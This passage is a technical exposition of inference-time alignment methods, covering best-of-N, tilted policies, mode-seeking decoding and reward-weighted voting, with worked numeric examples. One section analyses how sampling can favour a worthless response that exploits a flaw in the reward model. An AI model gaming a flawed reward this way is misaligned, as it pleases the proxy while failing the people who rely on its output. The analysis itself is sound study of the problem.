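The threshold rule uses its KL budget poorly because it treats everything above the threshold alike, but it uses computation well. With an average of D draws, its win rate is 1/(2D) below 1, while that of best-of-D is 1/(D + 1) below 1. Beirami and colleagues leave open how to design a sampler with the best trade-off between reward, KL divergence and computation, and suggest that such a sampler might combine the two rules.

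The developer can also estimate the threshold rule's KL divergence from the number of draws, without knowing any response's probability. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1. The term 1/k appears only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)^k, so the estimate's average is the sum of (1 − w)^k/k over all k. This sum is log(1/w), which is the KL divergence, so the estimate is unbiased.

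A fixed threshold can require many draws on difficult prompts. If only one response in 10,000 reaches it, the procedure needs 10,000 draws on average to return an answer, and if none does, it never stops.

### Accepting or rejecting at each step

Exact rejection sampling of whole responses becomes impractical as they get longer. In the memoryless model with tokens A, B and C, scores of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, it takes 2.77 draws on average to accept one token. A 100-token response therefore takes 2.77^100, or about 10^44, draws of whole responses. Accepting or rejecting each token separately gives the same tilted policy after about 277 token draws.

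Soft best-of-N has a similar problem. For m independent tokens, V equals R^m − 1, where R is the mean of the squared token weight divided by the square of its mean. Here R is 1.43, so for 100 tokens the bound becomes useful only when N is well above 3 × 10^15. (Mayrink Verdun and colleagues give (R − 1)^m instead, which fails even at N = 1. It then tends to zero as m grows, although the output is just π_ref and the tilted policy moves further away from it.)

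With a real language model, the score of a partial response does not show how the finished response will turn out. The correct quantity to use is the partial response's soft value, the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the model's possible completions. Tilting each step by the exponential of this value reproduces π_β exactly. There are too many completions to compute the average, so a second network has to estimate it.

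*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds a sampler on such estimates. Stepwise rejection needs an upper limit on the soft value, and a single limit for all steps is usually far too high. The method therefore learns a separate limit, or baseline, for each partial output, so the limit for a poor start can be lower than the limit for the best one. The baseline is allowed to be too low for a fraction δ of proposals, all of which are accepted. As with an underestimated r_max, this saves draws but introduces some error. The method is named after the Chernoff bound, an inequality for tail probabilities that it uses to set the baseline.

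The main guarantee concerns total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Between the sampler's output and the policy tilted by the estimated values, this distance is at most

[2δ/(1 − c)²] Σ_t exp(J_t + 2ε)

Here c limits how often proposals exceed the baseline at any one partial output, J_t is the lowest achievable training loss at step t, and ε is the error from training on finite data. The true tilted policy may be further away. A separate bound on that distance multiplies the error of the value estimates by e^(2B)/2 (about 11,000 at B = 5), where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β.

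In a test on a two-dimensional diffusion model, the reward region had a probability of about 0.001. The learned baselines matched stepwise rejection sampling with 5.5 times the computation of a plain sample, whereas rejection used 69 times. Best-of-N needed about seven times as many queries as the learned baselines for comparable results. Neither stepwise sampler matched the true tilted policy, because the estimated values contained errors.

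Madhow and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, with a third of a point for each correct letter. Plain samples averaged 0.766 and best-of-2 averaged 0.893. The learned baselines reached 0.885 with 1.21 times the computation of a plain sample and 0.917 with 1.59 times, which is 20 to 40 per cent fewer queries than best-of-2. These figures exclude the training of the value estimates and baselines. The runs used δ = 0.5, where the bound above is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The evidence for accuracy in this test is that the rewards were close to those of rejection sampling.

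The theory covers ordinary language models with a limit on response length, but all the experiments used diffusion models.

### Exact sampling under a wrong reward

An exact sampler removes the error of approximating the target policy, but it doesn't correct a target built on the wrong reward. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the true reward can rise and then fall under exact tilting, as it can under best-of-N.

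Suppose that in the original three-outcome example C is a worthless response that exploits a flaw in the reward model, so the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The expected true reward is then the probability of B. Under exact tilting, it rises from 0.600 in the reference policy to 0.611 at β = 1, then falls to 0.435 at β = 0.5 and 0.099 at β = 0.25. At 0.445 nats from the reference, the exact optimum has an expected true reward of 0.523, while best-of-4 has 0.648. The tilted policy has a higher expected proxy reward at that distance because it returns C more often.

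A fixed number of draws also limits the damage from an extreme score. If the flawed reward model gives C a score of 20 instead of 2, exact sampling at β = 1 almost always returns C. Soft best-of-4 at the same temperature returns it only 34 per cent of the time, because the other batches of four do not contain it.

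## Best-of-N as a search for the most probable response

"The mode" can have four meanings in the claim that best-of-N finds it. The table shows which response fits each meaning in the three-outcome example, where A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Target | Response in the example |
|---|---|
| Most probable response under π_ref | B |
| Highest-reward response | C |
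| Most probable response under the tilted policy | B if β is above 0.558, C if it is below |
| Most probable output of best-of-N | B up to N = 6, C from N = 7 |

The tilted policy's mode changes from B to C where exp(1/β) = 6, because B is six times as probable as C under the reference policy. Best-of-6 returns B 53 per cent of the time and C 47 per cent, while best-of-7 returns B 48 per cent and C 52 per cent. In general, if the highest-reward response has reference probability p, it is the most probable output of best-of-N by the time N reaches about 0.69/p, because best-of-N then returns it at least half the time.

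The tilted policy and best-of-N can have different modes even at the same KL divergence from the reference. Best-of-6 has a KL divergence of 0.654 nats, and its mode is B. The tilted policy with the same divergence has mode C, which it returns with probability 0.52, compared with 0.45 for B.

### Scoring by the model's own probability

With enough samples, best-of-N returns the response its score ranks highest. It therefore finds the mode of π_ref only if the score ranks the mode first, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a reward for helpfulness or correctness. The model's own log-probability, log π_ref(y), and any increasing function of it always rank the mode first.

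With this score, all four targets are the same response at every N and β. The highest-scoring response is the mode of π_ref by definition. Tilting by log π_ref gives a policy proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which keeps the responses in the same order of probability. Best-of-N also preserves the order, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that is larger for higher-ranked responses. In the example, the ranking is now B, A, C, and best-of-4 returns B with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or 0.974.

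How many samples does the search need? If the mode has probability p, all N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most exp(−Np). To keep this below a failure probability ρ, it is enough to take

N ≥ log(1/ρ)/p

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and extend it to the case where any response at least 1 − γ times as probable as the mode is acceptable. In that case, p is the total probability of all such responses.

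If the most probable reply to a question about the capital of France has probability 0.8, the formula gives six draws for a 99 per cent chance of finding it, though three are enough. For a 500-token essay, if each token of the most probable version has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole essay has probability 0.9^500, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²³. A 99 per cent chance of finding that essay requires about 3.5 × 10²³ draws.

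With a practical number of samples, best-of-N returns a response that is unusually probable but still far less probable than the mode. In the memoryless model with tokens A, B and C, a typical 100-token response has a log-probability of about −90, and the mode, B repeated 100 times, has a log-probability of −51. Best-of-64 reaches about −77, roughly a third of the way from the typical response to the mode.

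For short replies, we can also use the scores to tell when the search is over. An unseen response can have a probability of at most one minus the total probability of the distinct candidates so far. If the best candidate is more probable than this remainder, it must be the mode. A candidate with probability above one half always passes this test.

### The ceiling on KL divergence

When responses are scored by their probability, the KL divergence of best-of-N levels off at log(1/p), where p is the probability of the mode. No response is more probable than the mode, so no other score with a single top response has a lower ceiling. In the three-outcome example the ceiling is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, compared with 2.30 nats under the original reward. For the reply with probability 0.8 it is 0.22 nats, although the formula log N − (N − 1)/N already gives 2.05 nats at N = 20. For the 500-token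 essay it is 53 nats, and the KL divergence does not come close to that at any feasible N.

Beirami and colleagues' measurements on Gemma 2 9B show this difference between prompts. With log-likelihood as the score, two prompts, including the one about the capital of France, each had a top response that the model produced often. For both, the estimated KL divergence was well below the formula's value and very close to the upper bound d_N(ε), where ε is the probability of the top response. The other prompts included requests to describe a computer motherboard and to give three health tips.

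Beirami and colleagues estimated ε from 100 samples. This is reliable when a prompt has a common top response, since 100 draws miss a response of probability 0.05 only 0.6 per cent of the time. On open-ended prompts the samples probably do not include the mode. The best candidate cannot be more probable than the mode, so the estimate of ε can only be too low, which makes the upper bound larger than necessary but still valid. The four hand-picked prompts illustrate the ceiling but cannot show how often it matters.

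### Training a model towards its own mode

Huang and colleagues use likelihood-scored best-of-N to explain how a language model might improve by training on its own output. Such training cannot add information, but it might make the model's existing knowledge easier to access. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every model. A model may therefore be better at recognising a good response than at producing one.

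A self-reward is any score that comes from the model alone. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as moving a model towards responses with a high self-reward, and their theory uses log π_ref as the self-reward. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the most probable response under π_ref a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

In practice, the modal response only needs a probability above one half for greedy decoding to find it. Every prefix of that response must then also have a probability above one half, so at each step the correct next token is more probable than all others combined. Below one half, greedy decoding can fail. For example, one first token might have probability 0.6 and lead to two equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding then returns a response with probability 0.3 and misses the one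 with probability 0.4.

The difficulty of sharpening depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure as the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(mode):

C = E_x[1/π_ref(mode | x)]

Hard prompts dominate this average. If the mode has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501.

The training method draws N responses to each of n prompts, keeps the most probable response to each and trains a model on the results. Let N = N* log(2/δ). With high probability, the fraction of prompts on which the trained model gives the mode a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

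log(|Π|)/(δn) + C/N*

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. The first term is the error from learning on a limited number of prompts, and the second covers prompts on which best-of-N is unlikely to find the mode. By Markov's inequality, 1/π_ref(mode) exceeds N* on at most a fraction C/N* of prompts. On all others, best-of-N misses the mode with probability at most δ/2.

Making both terms smaller than ε takes a total number of samples of the order of C log(|Π|) log(1/δ)/(δε²). Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some classes of models, any method that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt and reads their probabilities needs at least about

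C log(|Π|) / [ε²(1 + log(C/ε))]

samples. The two results agree apart from logarithms and the dependence on δ, so in the worst case no method of this kind can do much better than training on best-of-N.

The guarantee assumes that some model in the class reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly, which Huang and colleagues call a non-trivial assumption. It can also require far more samples than necessary. With C = 501 and a target of ε = 0.01, N* is about 50,000 before constants, but N* = 1,000 would cover every prompt in the example. An adaptive version avoids some of this waste by sampling until the number of samples times the highest probability found so far reaches a set value. It stops early on easy prompts, so the total number of samples grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

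KL-regularised training with the same self-reward needs a small β to separate the mode from a close runner-up. If the mode is only 10 per cent more probable than the runner-up, the tilted policy makes it 1.1^(1 + 1/β) times as probable, so a ratio of 99 to 1 requires β of about 0.02. Huang and colleagues therefore assume a minimum margin for this method. Best-of-N doesn't need one, because it picks the mode over the runner-up whenever both are among the candidates. However, a version of the KL-regularised method that actively explores unfamiliar responses can avoid the dependence on coverage if the models have enough structure. In their example, where the unnormalised log-probability is a linear function of known features, the number of samples depends on the number of features and not on C.

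Huang and colleagues suggest that C may be small in practice, because other experiments find good responses among modest numbers of samples. But in those experiments, any response with a correct answer counts as good. A model can solve a problem in half its attempts without writing the same solution twice, so the most probable full solution may still be extremely rare.

### Whether the mode is worth finding

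Searching for the most probable response assumes that it is a good one. The main evidence against this comes from machine translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered between 16 and 58 per cent of the total probability on average. On the separate test sets, they covered 7 to 9 per cent for German and less than 1 per cent for Nepali and Sinhala.

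Eikema and Aziz approximated the mode by beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the translation it found appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 5 to 8 per cent of sentences. They concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Stahlberg and Byrne had reported in 2019 that the true mode of a translation model was often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz rarely sampled the empty string, and when it did appear among 1,000 samples, it appeared only 1.2 times on average.

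Likelihood-scored best-of-N can still return a rare response like this most of the time if N is large enough. Suppose the empty translation has probability 0.001 and every other translation is less probable. Ordinary sampling returns the empty translation 0.1 per cent of the time, best-of-20 about 2 per cent and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent.

Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the other samples. An empty translation resembles almost none of them, so it scores poorly. With 30 samples, the method's average METEOR score (an automatic measure of translation quality) on the test sets was 28.8, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. It did better than beam search on average across the Nepali and Sinhala pairs but worse on the German pairs. The method also used METEOR to measure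 similarity between candidates, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replied that a bad mode does not imply a bad model, or even that high-probability text is generally bad. They imagine a task with 2^100 equally good responses, such as writing the abstract of a paper, where a small fraction of the training examples are drawn at random from ten bad responses. A perfectly trained model has a bad mode if that fraction exceeds about 10/2^100, or 8 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the fraction would have to exceed one third. Open-ended tasks are the most vulnerable because the probability is spread over so many good responses.

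Their exact searches fit this explanation. The mode was empty for 58 per cent of sentences in a Chinese–English translation model and for 71 per cent of prompts in LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023. It was empty for 16 per cent of prompts in Alpaca and 8 per cent in Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were requests for a single fact.

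Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable output of a given length. In the translation model and a story-writing model, these outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. The computation needed for exact search limited the test to 12 tokens. Fixing the length would not have been enough for the LLaMA models, whose most probable outputs sometimes repeated the prompt. For LLaMA-7B, the researchers used an approximate search guided by a classifier, and human raters preferred its outputs to those of ordinary beam search. The equivalent in best-of-N is to discard candidates with a known fault before choosing the most probable one, but this works only for faults the developer has thought of.

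Searching for probable text can also remove errors. Yoshida and colleagues describe a model that writes good 100-word stories but misspells each word with probability 0.1. A typical sample has ten errors, while the most probable stories have none. (The paper gives the chance of an error-free sample as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.) If all misspellings are equally likely, choosing the most probable of 100 samples reduces the average number of errors to about three, without coming near the mode. A moderate N can therefore filter out varied, individually improbable mistakes while being too small to find a rare, degenerate response such as the empty string.

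In December 2024, Huang and colleagues tested this approach on reasoning problems in mathematics, logic and science. They drew up to 50 responses from models including Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and chose the response with the highest log-probability. This was more accurate than a single sample for every combination of model and task, and more accurate than greedy decoding for many but not all of them. In every combination they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

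Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples. This does not mean that the search had found the mode, because the highest of N scores rises more and more slowly as N grows, even if the search never reaches the mode. If log-probabilities are normally distributed, going from 10 samples to 50 adds less than half as much as going from 1 to 10.

For some combinations, accuracy fell as N grew. Some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be informative. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic problems, best-of-N favoured short responses that left out the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, or voting on the final answer, generally gave larger improvements.

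Huang and colleagues also trained two models on their own best-of-50 responses. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19 per cent on competition mathematics, 12 per cent on logic problems and 2 per cent on school arithmetic. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 9 per cent on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of nearly 6. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint during training. The trained Phi-3.5-Mini did not fully match best-of-50 sampling.

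*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares upper bounds on the error of minimum Bayes risk decoding and of mode-seeking. Both bounds shrink like 1/√n with n samples, and the bound for minimum Bayes risk is smaller once n is large enough. The n required can be large. If the similarity measure uses text embeddings with 768 dimensions, a common size, and the training data are unlimited, it is about 180,000 for a failure probability of 0.1. The comparison is also weak evidence about actual performance, because neither bound is known to be tight and the two errors measure different things.

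The bound for mode-seeking is also of little use for long text. The error is the human probability of the best choice minus that of the selected response, so it cannot exceed the probability of the mode. With 1,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1, the bound is at least 0.29, so it is informative only if the mode is more probable than that. Ichihara and colleagues also estimate the mode by the most frequent sample, which requires the mode to appear repeatedly, whereas likelihood-scored best-of-N needs to draw it only once.

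### The mode of the tilted policy

A developer who has a reward may want the most probable response under the tilted policy instead of under π_ref. Since π_β is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), its mode is the response that maximises

log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β

Given enough samples, best-of-N finds this response if it scores by the whole expression, but if it scores by r alone it finds the highest-reward response, however improbable. In the three-outcome example at β = 1, the combined scores of A, B and C are −1.20, 0.49 and −0.30, so the combined score correctly selects B, whereas reward alone selects C. At β = 0.5, B scores 1.49 and C scores 1.70, so both methods select C.

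In the Bayesian interpretation of Korbak and colleagues, searching for the most probable response is literally maximum a posteriori decoding. Eikema and Aziz note that the term does not really fit ordinary translation models, which have no prior over translations.

Finding the mode of the tilted policy is different from sampling from that policy. At β = 1, the tilted policy returns B 61 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.18 nats. When N is large, best-of-N with the combined score almost always returns B, and its divergence is 0.51 nats.

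The combined score can also bring back the preference for short responses. Every extra token lowers log π_ref unless the model was certain of it. If each token lowers it by 0.5 nats on average, 50 extra tokens lower it by 25, and at β = 0.1 the longer response needs 2.5 more points of reward to be the mode. The tilted policy may still produce mostly long responses, because there are many more of them, even though its most probable response is short.

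## Voting, best-of-N and the most common answer

Finding a mode is much easier when the outcomes are final answers instead of whole responses. A model may write a thousand different solutions to a problem and end nearly all of them with one of three numbers. The probability of an answer a is the total probability of the responses that end in it:

p(a) = Σ_{y ending in a} π_ref(y)

This sum has too many terms to compute, so a developer can't score a candidate by p(a) the way likelihood-scored best-of-N scores it by π_ref(y), but can estimate p(a) by counting. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, draws N responses and returns the most common final answer, without using a reward. As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a) by the law of large numbers, so the result approaches the mode of the answer distribution.

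The number of votes needed depends on the lead of the top answer. Let Δ be the difference in probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Count +1 for each response that ends in the top answer, −1 for each that ends in the runner-up and 0 for any other. The average count is Δ, and the runner-up can draw level only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−NΔ²/2). With K possible answers, adding up the same bound for every rival gives

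probability of error ≤ (K − 1) exp(−NΔ²/2)

So 2 log((K − 1)/δ)/Δ² votes are enough to keep the error probability at or below δ. This number scales as 1/Δ² because the expected lead after N votes grows like NΔ and its random variation grows like √N, so the lead exceeds the variation once N is of the order of 1/Δ².

### Voting compared with a perfect verifier

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare majority voting with best-of-N when both aim at the correct answer. They assume that the correct answer is the mode, with a lead of Δ, and that the reward is highest for the correct answer alone. Best-of-N then fails only if the correct answer never appears. Its probability is at least Δ, so the probability of failure is at most (1 − Δ)^N. The theorems state that a success rate of 1 − δ needs at most

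2 log(1/δ)/Δ² samples for voting, and 2 log(1/δ)/Δ samples for best-of-N

For each method they also construct a problem on which fewer than about 1/Δ² or 1/Δ samples fail with constant probability. (Their proof for voting limits the total error in all the answer frequencies in a way that fails when there are many answers. The argument above avoids this, at the cost of the factor K − 1 inside the logarithm.)

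Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is correct, so its lead over the second is 0.05. By the theorems, about 2,400 samples are enough for voting to succeed 95 per cent of the time, and 120 are enough for best-of-N. Both figures are higher than necessary. A normal approximation gives about 810 for voting, and best-of-N with a perfect verifier needs only six, since 1 − 0.6^6 is 0.953. Voting improves slowly, from 40 per cent accuracy with one sample to 42 per cent with three and about 71 per cent with 100.

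Best-of-N needs far fewer draws than its bound because the number depends on the probability of the correct answer, 0.40, and not on its lead. The lead appears in the theorem only because the bound covers the worst case, in which the correct answer has a probability barely above Δ and a huge number of wrong answers share the rest. Voting also needs only on the order of 1/Δ samples on that problem, because the wrong answers almost never repeat and the correct one wins as soon as it appears twice. The worst case for voting has just two answers, with probabilities (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, and best-of-N with a perfect verifier solves it in about five draws however small Δ is. The advantage of best-of-N therefore ranges from almost nothing to far more than the factor of 1/Δ that the two bounds suggest.

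The second premise matters more than the first. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that assuming a perfect reward loses no generality, because p(a) is highest at the correct answer and could serve as the reward. But p(a) is unknown, and voting needs 1/Δ² samples to estimate it well enough to separate the top two answers. With a perfect verifier, best-of-N can find the correct answer even if it is not the mode. If the answer with probability 0.35 were correct, best-of-N would find it 95 per cent of the time with seven draws.

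### Imperfect rewards

With a learned reward model, best-of-N can remain unreliable however many samples it uses.

As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the reward's range, so only the very highest-scoring responses matter. Let p be the probability of the correct answer under π_ref, and compare the fraction of correct responses that score above some threshold with the fraction of incorrect ones that do. Suppose the ratio of these fractions tends to c as the threshold rises. Among responses above a high threshold, the share that are correct is then close to

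c p / (1 + (c − 1) p)

*Majority of the Bests* proves that best-of-N's probability of returning the correct answer tends to this value. The theorem requires the scores of correct and incorrect responses to have the same upper limit and continuous, strictly increasing distributions. The probability instead tends to 1 if only correct responses can reach the top scores, and to 0 if only incorrect ones can.

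In the example with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, suppose correct responses are three times as likely as incorrect ones to score extremely highly. Best-of-N's success rate then tends to 1.2/1.8, or two thirds, as N grows. It fails the other third of the time because a wrong answer gets the top score by chance.

In a real case the paper gives from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered one mathematics question correctly 30 per cent of the time. Selection with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, raised this figure, but it stayed below 80 per cent even at large N. Of 500 mathematics questions from the benchmark, about 175 had a best-of-64 success rate between 10 and 90 per cent.

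### Majority of the Bests

If best-of-N returns the correct answer more often than any other, the obvious remedy is to run it many times and take a vote. This would cost N samples for every vote. *Majority of the Bests* uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that reuses a single sample by drawing from it repeatedly:

1. Draw N responses and score them all.
2. Pick m of them at random with replacement, where m is smaller than N, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
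3. Repeat the second step many times (10,000 is usually enough) and return the answer recorded most often.

Only the first step uses the language model. The repetition is also unnecessary, because the shares have an exact formula. If the responses are sorted from worst to best, the k-th is the winner of a random batch with probability

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

This is the best-of-N formula F^N − (F⁻)^N, applied to the sample instead of the model. The method is therefore a vote weighted by each response's rank. At m = 1 all responses have equal weight, which gives majority voting. As m increases, the top response takes nearly all the weight and the method approaches best-of-N.

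The next table shows nine responses with three different answers, and m = 3.

| Answer | Places in the ranking, best first | Votes | Share of best-of-3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4th, 5th, 7th, 8th | 4 | 0.244 |
| 15 | 2nd, 3rd, 6th | 3 | 0.457 |
| 20 | 1st, 9th | 2 | 0.299 |

Majority voting returns 12, the most common answer, and best-of-9 returns 20, the top-scoring one. Majority of the Bests returns 15, which does well on both frequency and score.

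Statisticians normally make bootstrap batches as large as the original sample, but here that makes the method return the same answer as best-of-N. With m = N, the top-scoring response appears in a batch with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.632, and it wins every batch it appears in. Its answer therefore always gets more than half the votes.

The consistency theorem therefore requires m to grow without limit while m/N shrinks to zero, for example with m = √N. It also requires a finite number of possible answers, each of which meets the conditions of the earlier theorem when compared with all the others combined. The estimated distribution of best-of-m answers then converges to the true one. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover pass/fail scores. It also does not guarantee that the mode is correct. If the reward model favours a wrong answer strongly enough, the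 method returns that answer almost every time, whereas best-of-N would sometimes be right by luck.

A developer can set m to √N or choose it from the data. To choose it from the data, the developer tries m = N, 0.75N, 0.75²N and so on, and keeps the value at which the estimated distribution changes least from one step to the next. The two methods did about equally well.

The experiments covered five benchmarks, three language models and two reward models, with 500 questions per benchmark. Majority of the Bests was more accurate than best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives percentage accuracy at N = 128 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The weighted vote adds up the raw reward scores of the samples that give each answer.

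| Language model and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

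Plain voting beats best-of-N in five of the six rows, although it doesn't use the reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues present their theorem as support for the finding that best-of-N generally beats voting on reasoning tasks. These results show how much that ordering depends on the verifier. Majority of the Bests gains up to 11 percentage points over best-of-N but at most 2.5 over the weighted vote, so most of the improvement comes from combining votes with rewards, and less from the bootstrap specifically.

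The method helps most on questions of medium difficulty, where the mode is correct but best-of-N often fails to select it. It can do worse than best-of-N when the model rarely generates the correct answer but the reward model reliably scores it highest, because a batch of m responses contains fewer correct ones than the full set of N.

### Votes weighted by the reward

Voting can also estimate the mode of the tilted policy's answers, without drawing a single sample from that policy. The probability that the tilted policy gives answer a is

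p_β(a) = Σ_{y ending in a} π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The sum is an average over draws from π_ref, in which a response counts exp(r/β) if it ends in a and zero otherwise. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all draws. Replacing both averages with averages over N samples gives

estimate of p_β(a) = (sum of exp(r_i/β) over samples ending in a) / (sum of exp(r_i/β) over all samples)

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. The denominator is the same for every answer, so the developer only has to give each response exp(r/β) votes and return the answer with the highest total. As N grows, the winner converges to the most common answer under the tilted policy. Here the two comparisons, with the KL-constrained problem and with mode estimation, meet in one procedure. A very large β makes the weights equal and gives majority voting, while a β close to zero gives best-of-N. (Soft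 best-of-N picks a single response at random with the same weights.)

The three answers in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If every response with the second answer has a reward of 0.5 and all others have a reward of 0, then at β = 1 the tilted policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.33, 0.47 and 0.20. The weighted vote therefore converges to the second answer, while the plain vote converges to the first.

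A small β makes the estimate noisy, because a few responses carry most of the weight. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, N weighted votes are equivalent to roughly N exp(−σ²/β²) equally weighted votes. This is a little over N/3 at β = σ and about N/55 at β = σ/2.

*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weights from rejection sampling. Instead of accepting or rejecting each response, the method weights it by its acceptance probability, exp((r − r_max)/β). Dividing by the total weight cancels r_max, so the vote does not require knowing the highest possible reward. For tasks without a single final answer, such as writing code, the method replaces exact agreement between answers with a measure of similarity between texts, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding.

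They tested the method on MATH-500 and a set of programming problems, with up to 256 samples. With a suitable β for each pair of generator and reward model, it mostly matched or beat the better of best-of-N and a vote weighted by raw scores, even where one of those did much worse than the other. For most pairs they used a β of 0.1, with scores between 0 and 1, so an extra 0.1 of score multiplied a response's weight by 2.7. For a small generator with a much stronger reward model they used 0.001, which makes the method practically best-of-N because an extra 0.01 of score multiplies the weight by 22,000.

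The developer can also use the acceptance probabilities to decide when to stop, sampling until their sum reaches a target. This sum is the expected number of responses that exact rejection sampling would have kept. With a strong mathematics model and a well-matched reward model, one response was enough on all but the hardest 15 per cent of MATH-500 problems. When a reward model trained on mathematics scored programming problems, its low scores led the method to draw far too many samples.

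The vote weighted by raw scores also has a clearly defined limit, although Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues present such a limit as an advantage of their method over it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that this vote converges to the answer with the largest sum of π_ref(y)ρ(y), where ρ is the raw score. For positive scores, this is the mode of the tilted policy with reward log ρ and β = 1. The practical difference is that adding a constant to every score can change the winner under raw weights but not under exponential weights. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, *Majority of the Bests* reports 54.9 per cent accuracy with raw weights from GRM and 76.2 per cent with plain voting. Negative scores could have caused this drop, because a vote with a negative score counts against its answer.

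Wu and colleagues also say, informally, that weighting raises the limiting accuracy whenever the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average, but this is not always true. Suppose the three answers have average scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Correct responses then average 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.51. The weighted totals are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.025, so the second answer wins, although the plain vote would have chosen the first. To raise accuracy, the reward model has to score the correct answer above its strongest rival, and it can fail to do so even when correct solutions score higher on average.

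Best-of-N itself can sample from a tilted policy when its reward is noisy. *Majority of the Bests* considers a score that is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, plus exponentially distributed noise with mean β. The ratio c is then exp(1/β), and the success rate of best-of-N tends to

p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

This equals the probability that the tilted policy gives the correct answer when the reward has no noise and the KL penalty has weight β. For p = 0.40 and β = 1 it is 0.64. With infinitely many samples, best-of-N on the noisy score therefore samples from the tilted policy for the clean one, and Majority of the Bests returns that policy's most common answer. The match depends on the exponential tail of the noise; with normal noise, c is infinite and best-of-N eventually succeeds. The developer cannot choose β here either, because β measures how bad the reward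 model is.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting converges to the mode even if the mode is wrong. Suppose again that the answer with probability 0.35 is correct and the one with 0.40 is not. A single sample is right 35 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 100 samples about 28 per cent and a vote over 800 about 5 per cent. As the number of samples grows, the probability that at least one is correct rises to practically 1.

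The accuracy of voting on a benchmark therefore tends to the proportion of problems on which the mode is correct. Wu and colleagues proved this in 2024 and showed that the average accuracy approaches the limit exponentially fast. The rate can still be slow: if the two most common answers have probabilities 0.40 and 0.35, the probability of error eventually halves about every 415 samples.

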